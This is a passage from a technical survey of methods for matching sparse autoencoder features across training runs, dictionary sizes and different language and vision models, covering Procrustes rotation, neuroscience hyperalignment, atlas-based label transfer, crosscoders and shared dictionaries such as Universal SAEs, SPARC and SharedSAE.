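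This criterion gave their overlaps of 42 per cent for Pythia 160M and 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, whose SAEs had about 131,000 features. In the Pythia comparison, the cosines formed separate clusters of close and poor matches, so the result does not come from a badly placed threshold within a single broad group. The cosine averaged 0.72 for features with the same partner in both matchings and 0.33 for those with different partners.

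The researchers then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for nine in total, and compared all 36 pairs. About 35 per cent of a typical SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. But if every feature had an independent 58 per cent chance of going unmatched in each new run, only about 1 per cent would go unmatched in all eight. Some features must therefore depend much more on the seed than others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* later measured this division over 96 runs.

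Many orphans had descriptions that scored high on the test of whether they predict the feature's activity, so an atlas built from one SAE would probably miss features that people would find meaningful. One orphan, described as responding to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, with a cosine of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. The percent-sign feature, by contrast, had a partner with a cosine of 0.75 and nearly the same description. Features that recurred in more SAEs had better descriptions on average, and the most frequently active features tended to recur, while the rarest did not.

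Paulo and Belrose varied the SAEs to see what affects the overlap:

- Wider dictionaries agreed less. An atlas-builder who enlarges the dictionary to capture rarer features can expect a smaller share of them to recur.
- Allowing more features to be active at once, by raising $k$ in TopK, also reduced agreement.
- Longer training increased agreement, so a short training run can make a host's features look less reproducible than they are.
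- SAEs that penalize the sum of the strengths agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity.

The effect of the sparsity rule helps explain why earlier researchers were more optimistic. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) tested two seeds and reported that its training runs were robust to the choice of seed. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies finding more than 90 per cent of GPT-2 features shared used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty. They also found such SAEs more stable, but TopK had become the standard.

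Training SAEs from the same seed can also make their features more alike. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. An earlier study had matched Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think its success probably depended on the shared seed. Anyone using public SAEs to estimate how well features match should therefore check how the SAEs were initialized.

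### Dictionaries of different sizes

One-to-one matching between a 768-feature dictionary and a 1,536-feature one leaves at least half of the larger dictionary without a partner. Setting the unmatched features aside doesn't solve the problem, because larger dictionaries also divide up the same material differently.

A broad feature may split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that split into three features for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Suvorikova and colleagues calculate that if a feature's activity divides into parts that never overlap, its activation correlation with each part is the square root of that part's share of its squared activity. Two equal parts each have a correlation of 0.71 with the original, and three equal parts each have 0.58. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore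 accept a split into two and reject a split into three, although neither split loses any of the original activity. Optimal transport can represent both cases by dividing the original feature's weight among the parts.

Features can also merge. Leask and colleagues imagine a small dictionary with three features for colours and three for shapes. A blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training favours this merging because it makes the code sparser, though the nine features contain no information that the six lacked. The "blue square" feature resembles both "blue" and "square", but matching it with either one leaves out half of what it represents.

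In absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words starting with L, which may be inactive on "lion" because a separate "lion" feature is active. In a dictionary without absorption, both features would be active on that word. Suppose "lion" accounts for a fifth of the general feature's squared activity in that dictionary. In the idealized model of Suvorikova and colleagues, optimal transport then sends 80 per cent of the feature's weight to the general feature in the dictionary with absorption and 20 per cent to the "lion" feature there. The model includes only the features involved in the absorption. In a full dictionary, thousands of others could also receive some of the weight, which makes the transport plan harder to interpret.

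Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to test which features of a larger dictionary are new and which repeat the content of a smaller one. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and measured the reconstruction error as they moved features from one to another. A feature is new if adding it to the smaller SAE reduces the error. If the error grows, the smaller SAE already covered that content, and the reconstruction now counts it twice.

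Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers used the highest decoder cosine as a guide. Features in the larger GPT-2 dictionary with no counterpart above 0.7 tended to reduce the error when added, and they called these novel. One example was a feature for "make sure" in the 1,536-feature dictionary, whose closest matches in the 768-feature dictionary had cosines of around 0.3. When it was active, the smaller SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. For two SAEs from Gemma Scope they lowered the threshold to 0.4, so a decoder cosine doesn't have the same meaning in every model.

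For the remaining features, they linked every pair above the threshold and swapped whole connected groups. A group might contain one feature from the small dictionary and three from the large one, or several from each. By adding novel features and then swapping groups, they moved in steps from 768 features to 12,288, and the average error fell at each step. A map between dictionaries of different sizes can therefore work if it connects groups of features. However, dictionaries of different sizes also come from different training runs. A second 768-feature SAE might contain some of the features that the first one lacked, so size alone may not explain every novel feature.

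Leask and colleagues tested whether SAE features merge several simpler ones by training a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE described 49,152 GPT-2 features using 2,304 directions, with about four active per feature. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries. But the meta-SAE captured only 55 per cent of the variation in the decoder directions. The researchers recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, since none of the sizes they tried gave a complete list of indivisible features.

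A high average similarity can hide many features that lack a close match. Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, trained a small transformer to write molecules as strings of characters, then trained SAEs with 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 features on each layer. For every feature in a smaller SAE, they found the highest cosine similarity between its decoder vector and any decoder vector in a larger SAE. In layers 3 to 5 these cosines averaged about 0.90, but only 55 to 65 per cent of features had a match above 0.9. This could happen if, for example, 60 per cent of features had a cosine of 0.97 and the rest 0.80. Matching was better in layer 1, where the average between the two larger sizes was 0.94 and more than 80 per cent of features had a match above 0.9.

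Varadi and colleagues suggest that splitting may explain the weaker recovery in deeper layers, though they did not test this. They also measured only how much of the smaller dictionary reappears in the larger one, not how many of the larger dictionary's features are new. An atlas that allows several dictionary sizes needs both measurements.

### Matching across models

Lan, Torr and colleagues made an early attempt to match features between different models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They avoided having to align tokens by comparing only models with the same tokenizer, such as Pythia 70M with Pythia 160M and Google's Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B. They ran a few tens of thousands of tokens of web text through each pair and matched each feature to the feature in the other model whose activations correlated most strongly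 with its own.

Their main question was whether the paired features have a similar arrangement in the two models, even if they are not identical. For example, if the features for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, are their partners close together in the other? They used two scores that don't depend on how either space is rotated:

- Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, lists the distances between all pairs of features within each model and measures how well the two lists agree in rank.
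- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each model's decoder directions to their main dimensions of variation, then finds combinations of dimensions that correlate best across the feature pairs.

The scores were highest between middle layers. Layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired features at random. Their RSA score was 0.195, compared with almost zero for random pairs. SVCCA allows each space to be stretched as well as rotated, which probably accounts for part of the gap. The evidence is stronger for a loose linear relation between the two sets of features than for matching distances between features within each set.

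These scores apply to a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs in which a feature's five strongest activations included punctuation, spaces or padding, and required partners to share at least one top token. They also removed cases where several features had the same partner. Typically about 20 per cent of pairs remained, but only 7 per cent did for two versions of Llama.

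The filtering could change the scores a lot. In a test with two SAEs trained on one small model, removing features for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, whereas removing features for randomly chosen tokens had no effect. For one pair of Pythia layers, keeping only one-to-one pairs raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35. The researchers argue that the discarded pairs were often mistakes. For example, a feature active on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" may represent names, while one active on the exclamation mark in "that cat ate!" may represent food. With so little text, matching by correlation could easily pair them.

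If that explanation is right, some of the discarded features have counterparts that the method failed to find, and more text might recover them. A feature active once in 10,000 tokens would appear only two or three times in the 22,500 tokens the researchers used for Gemma, too few for a reliable correlation. Raising the Pythia sample to 90,000 tokens gave broadly similar scores, but even 90,000 tokens is little text for rare features. The results support a common arrangement among the features that are easiest to pair, but do not establish whether the other four-fifths share it.

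Lan and colleagues ran two controls that bear on how much of the disagreement comes from the hosts. SAEs trained on a version of Pythia 70M with random weights had little similarity to SAEs trained on the real model, so the features' arrangement reflects what the model learned. But two SAEs trained on the real Pythia 70M with different seeds had an average SVCCA of only 0.376 at the same layer. The researchers trained these SAEs on 100 million tokens, about 1 per cent of the amount used for the public Pythia SAEs in their main comparison. A low score between two hosts may therefore mean only that one of the SAEs is poor.

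Later work still compares features by their activity but changes how the comparison uses it. *Semantic Convergence* keeps correlations and the same two scores, and compares one-to-one pairs with pairs in which several features may share a partner. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) addresses a weakness of correlation. If one feature is active only on "dog" and another only on "puppy", they are never active on the same token, so their correlation is zero even though the contexts in which they are active have similar meanings.

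Their method represents each feature by the 500 tokens on which it is most active, weighted by strength. To compare two features, it takes the activation vectors at all those tokens from a single layer, so that both sets of contexts lie in one space. Optimal transport finds how to move the weight of one feature's contexts onto the other's with the least total movement, and that total is the distance between the features. Contexts for "dog" and "puppy" would be close together, so the distance between those features would be small. Here optimal transport compares two features, whereas Suvorikova and colleagues use it to match two whole dictionaries.

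Cao and colleagues tested the method between layers of one model, sampling 100 features for each comparison. They used a language model to judge, from descriptions, whether the features in each matched pair were similar. The table shows the percentage of matches judged similar, alongside the best result from methods that compare decoder directions.

| Model and layers | Cao and colleagues | Best decoder-based method |
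|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 |

The advantage is large for Gemma but small for GPT-2, where it is within the margin of error in the first two rows. The GPT-2 SAEs decompose the residual stream, which carries much of its content from one layer to the next, while the Gemma SAEs decompose the separate output of each feedforward block. This probably makes Gemma's decoder directions less comparable between layers. The Gemma SAEs come from Gemma Scope and share a seed, which should, if anything, have helped the decoder-based methods.

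The judge compared written descriptions, so it could miss subtle differences. The researchers checked for these using features for adding two digits, where one feature might respond whenever the first digit is 5 and another whenever the second digit is 5. Volunteers saw the activity patterns without knowing which method had produced each match. They ranked the transport method's matches well above the others.

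The same procedure could in principle match features from different hosts. Researchers would take the tokens that most activate a feature of host B, find the matching positions in host A and use A's activations there. Cao and colleagues did not test this. Even within one model, most matches between distant layers failed the judge's test, though some late-layer features may have no counterpart in an early layer.

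## Rotating one model's activations onto a reference

Matching features one by one leaves many of them without a partner. Researchers can instead fit a single map that carries all of one model's activations into the space of another. The map gives every direction in the first space a position in the second, including the directions of features that one-to-one matching could not pair. The simplest map of this kind is a rotation. Brain researchers have used rotations for functional alignment since 2011 and have learned a good deal about where the method goes wrong.

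### Fitting the rotation

Suppose two models of equal width have read the same text. Matrix $A$ holds the first model's centred activations, with one row per matched token position, and $B$ holds the second model's activations at the same positions. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find

$$\min_R \|AR-B\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad R^\top R=I,$$

where the squared norm adds up the squares of all the entries. The condition allows only rotations and reflections, so $R$ preserves every length and angle among the first model's activations.

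Expanding the square gives

$$\|AR-B\|^2=\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top A^\top B),$$

because $AR$ has the same norm as $A$. The first two terms are fixed, so the best $R$ makes the trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes $A^\top B$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries $\sigma_i\ge 0$. The trace then equals $\sum_i z_{ii}\sigma_i$, where $Z=V^\top R^\top U$. Since $Z$ is also orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum is largest when $Z$ is the identity. That happens when

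$$R=UV^\top.$$

No iterative training is needed. One matrix product and one decomposition give the exact answer.

As an example, take two models of width two and leave centring aside. The first has activations (2, 0) and (0, 1) on two tokens, and the second has (0, 3) and (−1, 0). Then

$$A^\top B=\begin{pmatrix}0&6\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

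so $R$ is the last matrix, a quarter turn. It moves the first model's activations to (0, 2) and (−1, 0). The second token fits exactly and the first misses by 1, because a rotation cannot stretch. A feature of the first model with decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) moves to (−0.8, 0.6), and researchers can now measure its angle to the second model's features.

Some versions add one overall scaling factor. Here the best factor is 1.4, which reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.2. An unrestricted linear map could stretch one direction by a factor of 1.5 and fit both tokens perfectly, but two tokens are too few to show whether that stretch is real or noise.

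### From two individuals to a group

Hyperalignment extends Procrustes to many people. *Integrating anatomical and functional landmarks for interparticipant alignment of imaging data* sets out the procedure as a widely used software package implements it:

1. Take one person's responses to a film as the first template.
2. Rotate the second person's responses onto the template and average the two to get a new template. Rotate the third person's responses onto that, average again, and continue through the group.
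3. Average everyone's rotated responses from this first pass. Rotate each person's responses onto that mean, then average the results to get the final template.
4. Fit a rotation from each person to the final template. Researchers apply these last maps to new data.

In the second step, each newcomer gets half the weight in the new template, so in a group of ten the last person contributes half and the first only 1/512. The third step evens this out, but *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information* points out that the final space still depends on the order in which people enter. Generalized Procrustes analysis avoids this dependence by rotating everyone's data onto the current mean, recomputing the mean and repeating. Its solution is unique only up to a rotation of the whole common space, which changes the axes but not the distances. This is acceptable for Haxby and colleagues,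 who define information as the distances between response patterns and attach no special meaning to single axes. But if an atlas labelled the axes, those labels might not fit after a rerun, which could produce different axes.

The shared response model reduces the number of dimensions as well. It approximates each person's data $X_i$ as

$$X_i\approx S\,W_i^\top,\qquad W_i^\top W_i=I,$$

where $S$ holds the group's shared responses in $k$ dimensions and $W_i$ translates them into the voxels of person $i$. One way to fit it is to alternate between two steps: solve a Procrustes problem for each $W_i$ with $S$ fixed, then set $S$ to the average of the $X_iW_i$. The researcher chooses $k$. Haxby and colleagues note that dropping dimensions distorts the distances between patterns, but that it seems to filter out noise and can raise accuracy substantially.

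This design would suit language models because hosts of width 3,584 and 4,096 could both map into the same 1,000 dimensions. But the discarded dimensions may contain rare features. A feature active once in 10,000 tokens adds very little to the total variation, so a fit that keeps the largest shared dimensions could easily lose it.

### What people gain from functional alignment

Haxby and colleagues describe a test in which a program uses one person's brain activity to identify which short segment of a film they were watching, out of more than a thousand. The program compares that activity only with other people's responses, and the researchers fit the rotations on a different part of the film. On average, the program identified the correct segment 1.0 per cent of the time with anatomical alignment and 13.7 per cent with hyperalignment, where chance is below 0.1 per cent. They also found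 that maps carry over to other experiments when fitted to a varied film, but not when fitted to a narrow set of stimuli. Rotations between models probably also need to be fitted on varied text if they are to carry over to other text.

Ferrante, Boccato and colleagues (2024), in *Through their eyes*, tried to reconstruct the pictures that people were looking at. They trained a decoder on one person's responses to 8,859 pictures, then used 952 pictures that all four participants had seen to map the other three into that person's space. With anatomical alignment, the decoder performed only just above chance on the other three. With the functional mapping, it did about as well for them as for the person it was trained on, using roughly a tenth of the usual data from each.

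The researchers then mapped three people from another laboratory's dataset into the same space. In a two-option test, where chance is 50 per cent, the borrowed decoder predicted the right picture's features 73 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with 69 to 73 per cent for decoders trained on those people's own data. In a similar test on the images that both systems produced, the people's own decoders did better, scoring 76 to 81 per cent against 66 to 72 for the borrowed one.

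Functional alignment does not always beat anatomical alignment. *Integrating anatomical and functional landmarks* fitted its maps on film responses, then tested whether a classifier could tell which of 18 tasks or conditions a brain map came from. Accuracy was 87.2 per cent with anatomical alignment and 85.6 per cent with functional alignment. These task maps are fairly coarse, and anatomical alignment already puts coarse patterns in roughly the right place. Identifying film segments depends more on fine detail, and this is where Haxby and colleagues find the largest gains from functional alignment.

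Combining the two methods worked better than either alone. The researchers set each person's target to a weighted average of the group template and the person's own unrotated data, which biases the map towards leaving the data unrotated. With equal weights, accuracy rose to 93.6 per cent, and the combination also beat each method alone in three further groups of people.

The pull towards anatomy helps because a free rotation can combine any voxel with any other. Under the Procrustes formula, it can reconstruct a point in the left visual cortex from activity on the right side of the brain, and with noisy data some of those combinations will fit by accident. Researchers therefore restrict the rotation, for example by fitting a separate one in each of several hundred small regions or in overlapping patches called searchlights. Combining the searchlight rotations gives a map that is no longer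 an exact rotation.

*Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information* builds the restriction into the formula. It decomposes $X_i^\top M+kF$ instead of $X_i^\top M$, where $M$ is the template. Each entry of $F$ is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between two voxels, so the added term favours maps that keep activity close to its original position. A larger $k$ favours these maps more strongly. The added term also makes the solution unique.

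Separately trained language models offer no such distances. But when one model starts from another's weights, as a chat model does from its base model's, entry 17 of one residual stream probably still corresponds to entry 17 of the other, so a prior favouring maps close to the identity would be sensible.

### A labelled dictionary as the reference

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) use Procrustes to reuse labels across models. Their reference is a single sparse autoencoder from Gemma Scope, trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 labelled features. They repeat some tests with a version four times as large. They interpret GPT-2, three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Ministral 8B and three variants of Llama 3.1 8B without training a sparse autoencoder for any of them. They estimate that this reduces the cost of interpreting a new model by one to two orders of magnitude.

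They ran a million sentences through the models, half for fitting and half for testing, and kept each unit's strongest activation in each sentence. This avoids having to match tokens across different tokenizers. Taking the average instead of the maximum made the Procrustes map worse, which supports the concern that averaging dilutes features active on only a few tokens.

The fitted matrix $T$ has a row for every unit of the new model (a neuron, or an entry of the residual stream) and a column for every atlas feature. Its rows are perpendicular to each other and have length one. To find units related to chess, a researcher writes a query vector with a 1 at the atlas feature labelled "Chess-related terminology and figures" and zeros elsewhere, then ranks the units by how closely their rows match it. The top-ranked neuron in layer 3 of the base Llama model was active on sequences of chess moves,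 and the one in a later layer of the instruction-tuned version was active on text about chess software.

The first numerical test used 100 random atlas features. The researchers mapped each feature into the new model, ranked the test sentences by their similarity to the mapped vector, and checked whether sentences that activate the original feature ranked near the top. Average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was between 0.36 and 0.49 for GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and the instruction-tuned Llama. Chance was 0.046, and none of the four other methods exceeded 0.24. The map therefore preserves a lot of information about a typical feature, but a mapped feature is still far from an exact copy.

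The second test worked in the opposite direction. A language model wrote 20 sentences to fit the existing description of a Llama neuron. The researchers ran these through Gemma, averaged the atlas activations into a query, mapped the query into Llama and checked where the original neuron ranked. The score is the average of 1/rank, so 1 means the original neuron always ranked first. Procrustes scored 0.97 and linear regression 0.03.

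The test covered 454 neurons, chosen because their descriptions were reliable and the written sentences activated them. Randomly ranking 454 candidates would give the chance score of 0.015, so the test seems to have ranked only these neurons against each other, not the whole layer. Finding one neuron among thousands of vaguely described ones would be harder.

The failure of linear regression is surprising, because it can represent any rotation and much else besides. Its score depended on the number of sentences used for fitting:

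| Sentences | Linear regression | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 50,000 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 250,000 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| 500,000 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The collapse gets worse as data accumulates, whereas ordinary overfitting should fade. A more likely cause is the atlas features that are almost never active. If a feature is active on only three sentences out of half a million, regression can give it an enormous weight to improve the fit on those three without worsening the fit on the others. A larger sample contains more of these features. Two features that are nearly always active together can also receive huge weights of opposite sign. The predictions may remain reasonable, but the search compares a query with each neuron's whole row of weights, and a few huge entries can dominate that comparison. Procrustes cannot produce such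 entries because it keeps the sum of the squared weights in any row or column to at most one.

Ridge regression addresses the same weakness by penalizing large weights, but Puri and colleagues did not include it among their five methods. In the picture-decoding study, Ferrante and colleagues found that ridge regression outperformed Procrustes. Part of that lead may arise because they scored the maps on the same 952 pictures they used to fit them, which favours the more flexible method. But Haxby and colleagues report that loosening the rotation constraint slightly improves decoding between people. Evidence from both fields suggests that a map needs some limit on its weights, and that a strict rotation is one simple way to impose it.

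*sae it out loud cross model feature labeling with nla* uses ridge regression rather than Procrustes to carry features from Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma-3-27B. It fits the map on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, with a fifth held out. On the held-out sentences, the mapped and actual vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.868. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the cosine similarity between vectors for unrelated sentences.

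Puri and colleagues also tested whether mapped directions influence the new model. They built queries for ten concepts, such as London or sleeping, added each mapped vector to the model's activations at various strengths, and had a language model judge whether the generated text expressed the concept. When asked for a joke, a Llama model steered towards dogs and cats told one about a cat that joined a band.

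The measure is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved at its best strength. It was about 24 per cent for GPT-2 and for the largest Qwen model, and between 27 and 55 per cent for single layers of Llama. Steering five Llama layers at once raised it to 85 per cent with Procrustes, compared with 48 per cent for a method using plain correlations, 7 per cent for linear regression and 2 per cent for random directions. At one layer, the correlation method narrowly beat Procrustes.

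These results show that the mapped directions affect the new model's output, which a ranking test cannot establish. They are weaker evidence that individual features are mapped correctly. The query for sleeping combined 14 atlas features, and the judge only had to recognize the topic, so a map that mixed up several neighbouring sleep features would pass.

### One reference or an average

Puri and colleagues' atlas, like Talairach's, is based on a single individual. It can describe a new model only in terms of features that one SAE found in one layer of a fairly small Gemma model. If Llama distinguishes two chess openings and the Gemma dictionary has a single feature for chess, the atlas will label both "chess". A concept missing from the dictionary will appear as a mixture of the nearest features, without any warning to the user. Enlarging the dictionary from 16,000 to 65,000 features left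 the retrieval score at 0.97, but that test used only neurons with clear, easily described meanings, which a small dictionary is likely to cover.

The choice of reference may matter less when the individuals are alike. Ferrante and colleagues repeated their decoding with each of four people as the reference. Each time, both ridge regression and hyperalignment decoded other people's brain activity about as well as the reference person's. Haxby and colleagues similarly find that changing the reference brain leaves the overall alignment equally good but shifts where people appear to differ. That shift matters for an atlas because the list of features "missing" from a new model depends partly on which model is the reference.

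A reference averaged over many models depends less on the quirks of any one model and contains less noise, but it weakens rare features. If one model in ten has a feature and the others show nothing in that direction, the feature appears in the average at a tenth of its strength.

Averages also bias tests of alignment when the template includes data from the people being tested, as it did in most earlier studies. *Integrating anatomical and functional landmarks* compared templates made from the ten people under test with templates made from ten others, and found higher accuracy with the first kind. To see why, the researchers created artificial spots of activity and followed them through the maps. When the template included the person, 69 per cent of the activity (measured by its norm) stayed within the original spots, compared with 12 per cent when the template came from other people.

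When a template includes a person's own data, the two correlate voxel by voxel, which biases the fitted map towards leaving the data unchanged. This bias preserved some anatomical alignment, which helped the results. The effect shrinks as the group grows, but a panel of language models may have only four or five members, each contributing a fifth or more of the average. Researchers should therefore measure a template's quality on models that were not used to build it.

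### Why a good rotation leaves dictionaries different

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested rotation on nine versions of Pythia 70M that differ only in their training seed. It applied an SAE trained on one version to the activations of the others. Without a rotation, the SAE's average explained variance was between −2.11 and 0.75, depending on the layer. A negative value means that the SAE did worse than always guessing the mean. After a Procrustes rotation, the average was between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations, as one would expect if the axes of separately trained models are independent.

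A high explained variance after rotation is weaker evidence of shared features than it appears. As a control, McCann took a much smaller model trained to match brackets and fed its SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The SAE reconstructed the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 for activations rotated from another model. A rotation could therefore achieve most of its explained variance by aligning the directions in which activations vary most, without matching individual features.

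Comparing feature strengths is a stricter test. McCann ran the same SAE on both hosts' activations and correlated each feature's strength across matched positions. In Pythia, the average correlation was below 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, 15 to 51 per cent of features had correlations above 0.5. The rotation clearly recovers some shared structure, but most features still behave rather differently in the two hosts.

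Small errors in the rotation can explain some of this, because an SAE selects features by a threshold or a ranking. In the four-feature toy dictionary described earlier, the activation (3, 5) turns on the third feature. If the rotation is off by 14 degrees, the activation becomes roughly (1.7, 5.6) and turns on the second feature instead, with a response of 5.6 against the third's 5.5. The reconstruction still captures 92 per cent of the squared length, even though the feature has changed.

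One of McCann's results does not fit well with the rest. For SAEs trained separately on each host, the decoder directions matched across hosts with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers, before any rotation. If the hosts' axes were unrelated, even the best match among thousands of directions in a space of width 512 would rarely exceed 0.2. McCann concludes that decoder cosine is a misleading measure of universality. One possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random directions and barely changed during training, since the study used only about 65,000 tokens to train and evaluate them. In that case the match would come from the SAEs and would not be evidence about the hosts.

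McCann's own summary, *Features of SAEs are universal*, stresses that the rotation account is untested on models above 71 million parameters. It also says that finding a pair of large open models for which rotation fails to improve SAE transfer would refute the account.

Even a perfect rotation would not make two separately trained dictionaries agree. If $B=AR$ exactly, rotating the encoder rows and decoder directions of the first host's SAE gives a dictionary for the second host with the same codes and the same error. But an SAE trained from scratch on the second host need not learn that dictionary. Once the rotation is undone, comparing the two SAEs is like comparing two trained with different seeds on one host, where the correct map is the identity. The low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found between such SAEs therefore sets a rough ceiling on how many features can match, however good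 the rotation.

Puri and colleagues avoid this limit by using only one dictionary and transferring it between models with the map. The other way to avoid it is to train a single dictionary on activations from several models together.

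## Training one dictionary for several models

A shared dictionary gives every model in a panel the same list of features, so feature 500 in one model corresponds to feature 500 in all the others without a separate matching step. In most designs each model keeps its own decoder, because the models' widths differ, so feature 500 can add a different direction in each model. It counts as a single feature because it is active on the same text in every model. The designs differ in which models' activations they encode, how they choose the active features, and which activations the decoders reconstruct.

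### Crosscoders

At Anthropic, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed a design called the crosscoder. They used it first to follow features through the layers of one model and then to compare models. If $x_m$ is the activation of model $m$, the crosscoder computes a single code,

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W^m_{\rm enc}\,x_m+b_{\rm enc}\Big),$$

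and each model's decoder rebuilds that model's activation from it. The models' contributions add up before the ReLU, so a feature has one strength at each position, whichever model contributed most to it.

The loss adds up the squared errors of all the models and a sparsity penalty,

$$\sum_i f_i\sum_m\|W^m_{{\rm dec},i}\|,$$

where $W^m_{{\rm dec},i}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ in model $m$. Every model's direction adds to the penalty separately. If a feature helps to rebuild only one model, training can lower the penalty by shrinking its directions in the others almost to zero. The relative lengths of the directions then indicate which models have the feature, and this is how Jiralerspong and Bricken looked for differences between models from different developers.

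Researchers could in theory get the same result by training separate SAEs and grouping features with similar activity. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult because SAE training is so random, and they describe the crosscoder as doing the grouping during training. On the 18 layers of one model, a crosscoder reached a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of features. But it needed more computation to reach a given loss, about twice as much at large compute budgets.

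The main drawback for an atlas is that the code depends on every model in the panel, so someone who wants to interpret one model has to run all of them.

### Universal SAEs

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving each model its own encoder. Each training step picks one model at random, encodes its activations with TopK, and uses that code to reconstruct the activations of every model in the panel. It then updates the chosen model's encoder and decoder. Each encoder therefore learns to produce codes that work for all the decoders, and after training, a code can be computed from any single model's activations.

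The researchers trained a dictionary of 6,144 features on the final layers of three image models. ViT had learned to classify photographs, SigLIP to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2 to represent pictures without any labels. More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three, but a feature can be equally active in two models without being active on the same parts of the same pictures. On average, a feature that was active in DINOv2 was also active in the other two models only 27 per cent of the time. The figure was 33 per cent for ViT and 34 per cent for SigLIP. It was higher, at 50 to 80 per cent, for the hundred or so features that contributed most to the reconstruction. A few features were active only in DINOv2, including some for lines that converge towards a vanishing point.

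Thasarathan and colleagues also matched the shared dictionary to SAEs trained separately on each model. Only 23 per cent of features for SigLIP, 26 per cent for DINOv2 and 38 per cent for ViT had a match with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.5. They infer that joint training finds concepts that may not emerge in separate training. They may be right, but they compared the matches with a baseline of randomly drawn vectors, which shows only that the overlap is better than chance. Paulo and Belrose found that two ordinary SAEs for the same language model can share as little as 30 per cent of their features, though they used a stricter criterion for a match. Much of the mismatch could therefore be the usual variation between SAE training runs.

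### SPARC

A Universal SAE doesn't force different models to activate the same features for the same input. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) adds that constraint. Each model's encoder computes a response for every feature, the method sums each feature's responses across models, and TopK selects the $k$ features with the highest totals. All models must use these features, but each keeps its own activation strengths. Training then penalizes errors in reconstructing both a model's own activation and the other models' activations from its code.

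They tested the design on DINOv2 and on the image and text halves of CLIP, using captioned photographs with labeled objects. For each feature, they collected the labels of the 50 photographs that activated it most in each of two models, then measured the overlap between the two sets of labels. The score ranges from 0 (no shared labels) to 1 (identical sets).

| Version | Average overlap |
|---|---|
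| Joint selection and cross-reconstruction | 0.80 |
| Joint selection only | 0.73 |
| Cross-reconstruction only | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.17 |
| Universal SAE | 0.22 |

Joint selection accounts for most of the improvement, and part of that effect would occur even if the models ranked the photographs in unrelated orders. Suppose a feature is jointly selected on only 60 photographs, and every model gives it a positive strength on all of them. Each model's top 50 then comes from the same 60 photographs, so any two lists must share at least 40. The score of 0.80 is therefore weak evidence that the models themselves agree.

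Joint selection also brings back the crosscoder's drawback, because choosing the features requires responses from every model.

### How SharedSAE chooses features

Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE to combine joint selection with the ability to interpret one model alone. Each model $m$ has its own encoder, which gives responses

$$z_m=W^m_{\rm enc}(x_m-b_m)+b^m_{\rm lat},\qquad a_m=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_m).$$

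In half of the training steps, the program divides each model's responses by their overall length, adds these normalized "votes" and takes the $k$ highest totals:

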